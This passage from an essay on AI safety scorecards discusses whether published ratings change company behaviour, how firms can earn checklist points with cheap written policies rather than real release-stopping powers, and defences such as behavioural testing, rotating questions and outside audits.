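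A study of face recognition, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as an inspiration, used a stronger design. An earlier study had shown that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Raji and Buolamwini later tested those three companies again, along with Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier study had left out. The first three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those the earlier study had found. Five companies are too few to prove much, but the results for Amazon and Kairos give some idea of what would have happened without the publicity from the earlier study. Raji and Buolamwini also measured how the products performed, so no company could improve its result by writing a policy.

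A scorecard publisher could test whether publishing its recommendations influences companies. It could draft ten recommendations for each of nine companies, publish a random half and keep the rest sealed for a year. If companies adopted nine of the 45 published recommendations and only two of the 45 sealed ones, the publicity would be the likely reason. The drawback is that some good advice would stay secret during that year.

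### Two prices for the same point

Chatterji and Toffel found that firms responded most when improvement was cheap. That is worrying if the cheapest way to raise a score is to write something. Suppose a checklist gives a point to any company with a published process for stopping an unsafe release:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Publishes a policy that lets a safety committee advise a delay | Publishes a policy that lets a risk officer stop a release, and the chief executive can't overrule it |
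| Cost | $50,000 for lawyers | $120 million, if the officer delays one model for six weeks and it would have earned $20 million a week |
| Points | 1 | 1 |

Company B pays 2,400 times as much for the same point. If a third company gave its risk officer the same power but published nothing, it would get no point.

Real companies differ in this way. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A checklist could catch such weaknesses with questions about who can overrule or dismiss the officer and how often the officer has stopped a release. The last answer can be ambiguous, since an officer who has never stopped a release may be powerless or may have had no reason to act.

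### Defences against gaming

Graders can make cheap points harder to earn, but each defence makes it harder to compare one year's scores with the next.

The most direct defence against faked results is to test how companies behave. A grader could report a harmless flaw through a company's official channel and time the response, or test whether a chatbot follows its published rules. Faking a good result would then take nearly as much effort as earning one. But the products change every few months, and a grader can't run a new test on a model that a company has withdrawn, so the first year of testing would have no earlier scores for comparison.

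Changing the questions stops companies from preparing for the same test every year. The transparency index made the largest change, leaving only nine questions the same in 2025. On a 100-point scale based on those nine, each answer would be worth 11 points, which is too coarse to show a trend. The AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators and added two in 2026, which makes its editions easier to compare, but also easier for companies to prepare for. As a compromise, a publisher could keep a core of perhaps 40 questions, change the rest and report the two parts separately. It can also score one edition under both the old and new rubrics to show how much of a change in scores comes from the questions.

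Keeping new questions secret until the evidence has been collected would make them even harder to game. But it would also defeat much of the purpose, because companies wouldn't know which practices the grader wants them to adopt.

The Future of Life Institute has to take companies' official reports as true. Outside audits address this problem, which neither of the other defences can solve. METR's review of Anthropic showed how much an evaluator can learn from material that the public never sees. But suppose a company claims 70 points and an auditor rejects 10 of them. Its score falls to 60 although its conduct hasn't changed, and it now ranks below an unaudited rival that claims 65. A publisher can show that the audit caused the drop by printing the claimed and audited scores together in the first audited year. The ranking problem remains for as long as some companies refuse audits, and ranking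 audited and unaudited companies together would give companies a reason to refuse.

An audit's value also depends on the auditor's independence. The institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the outsiders who test their models.
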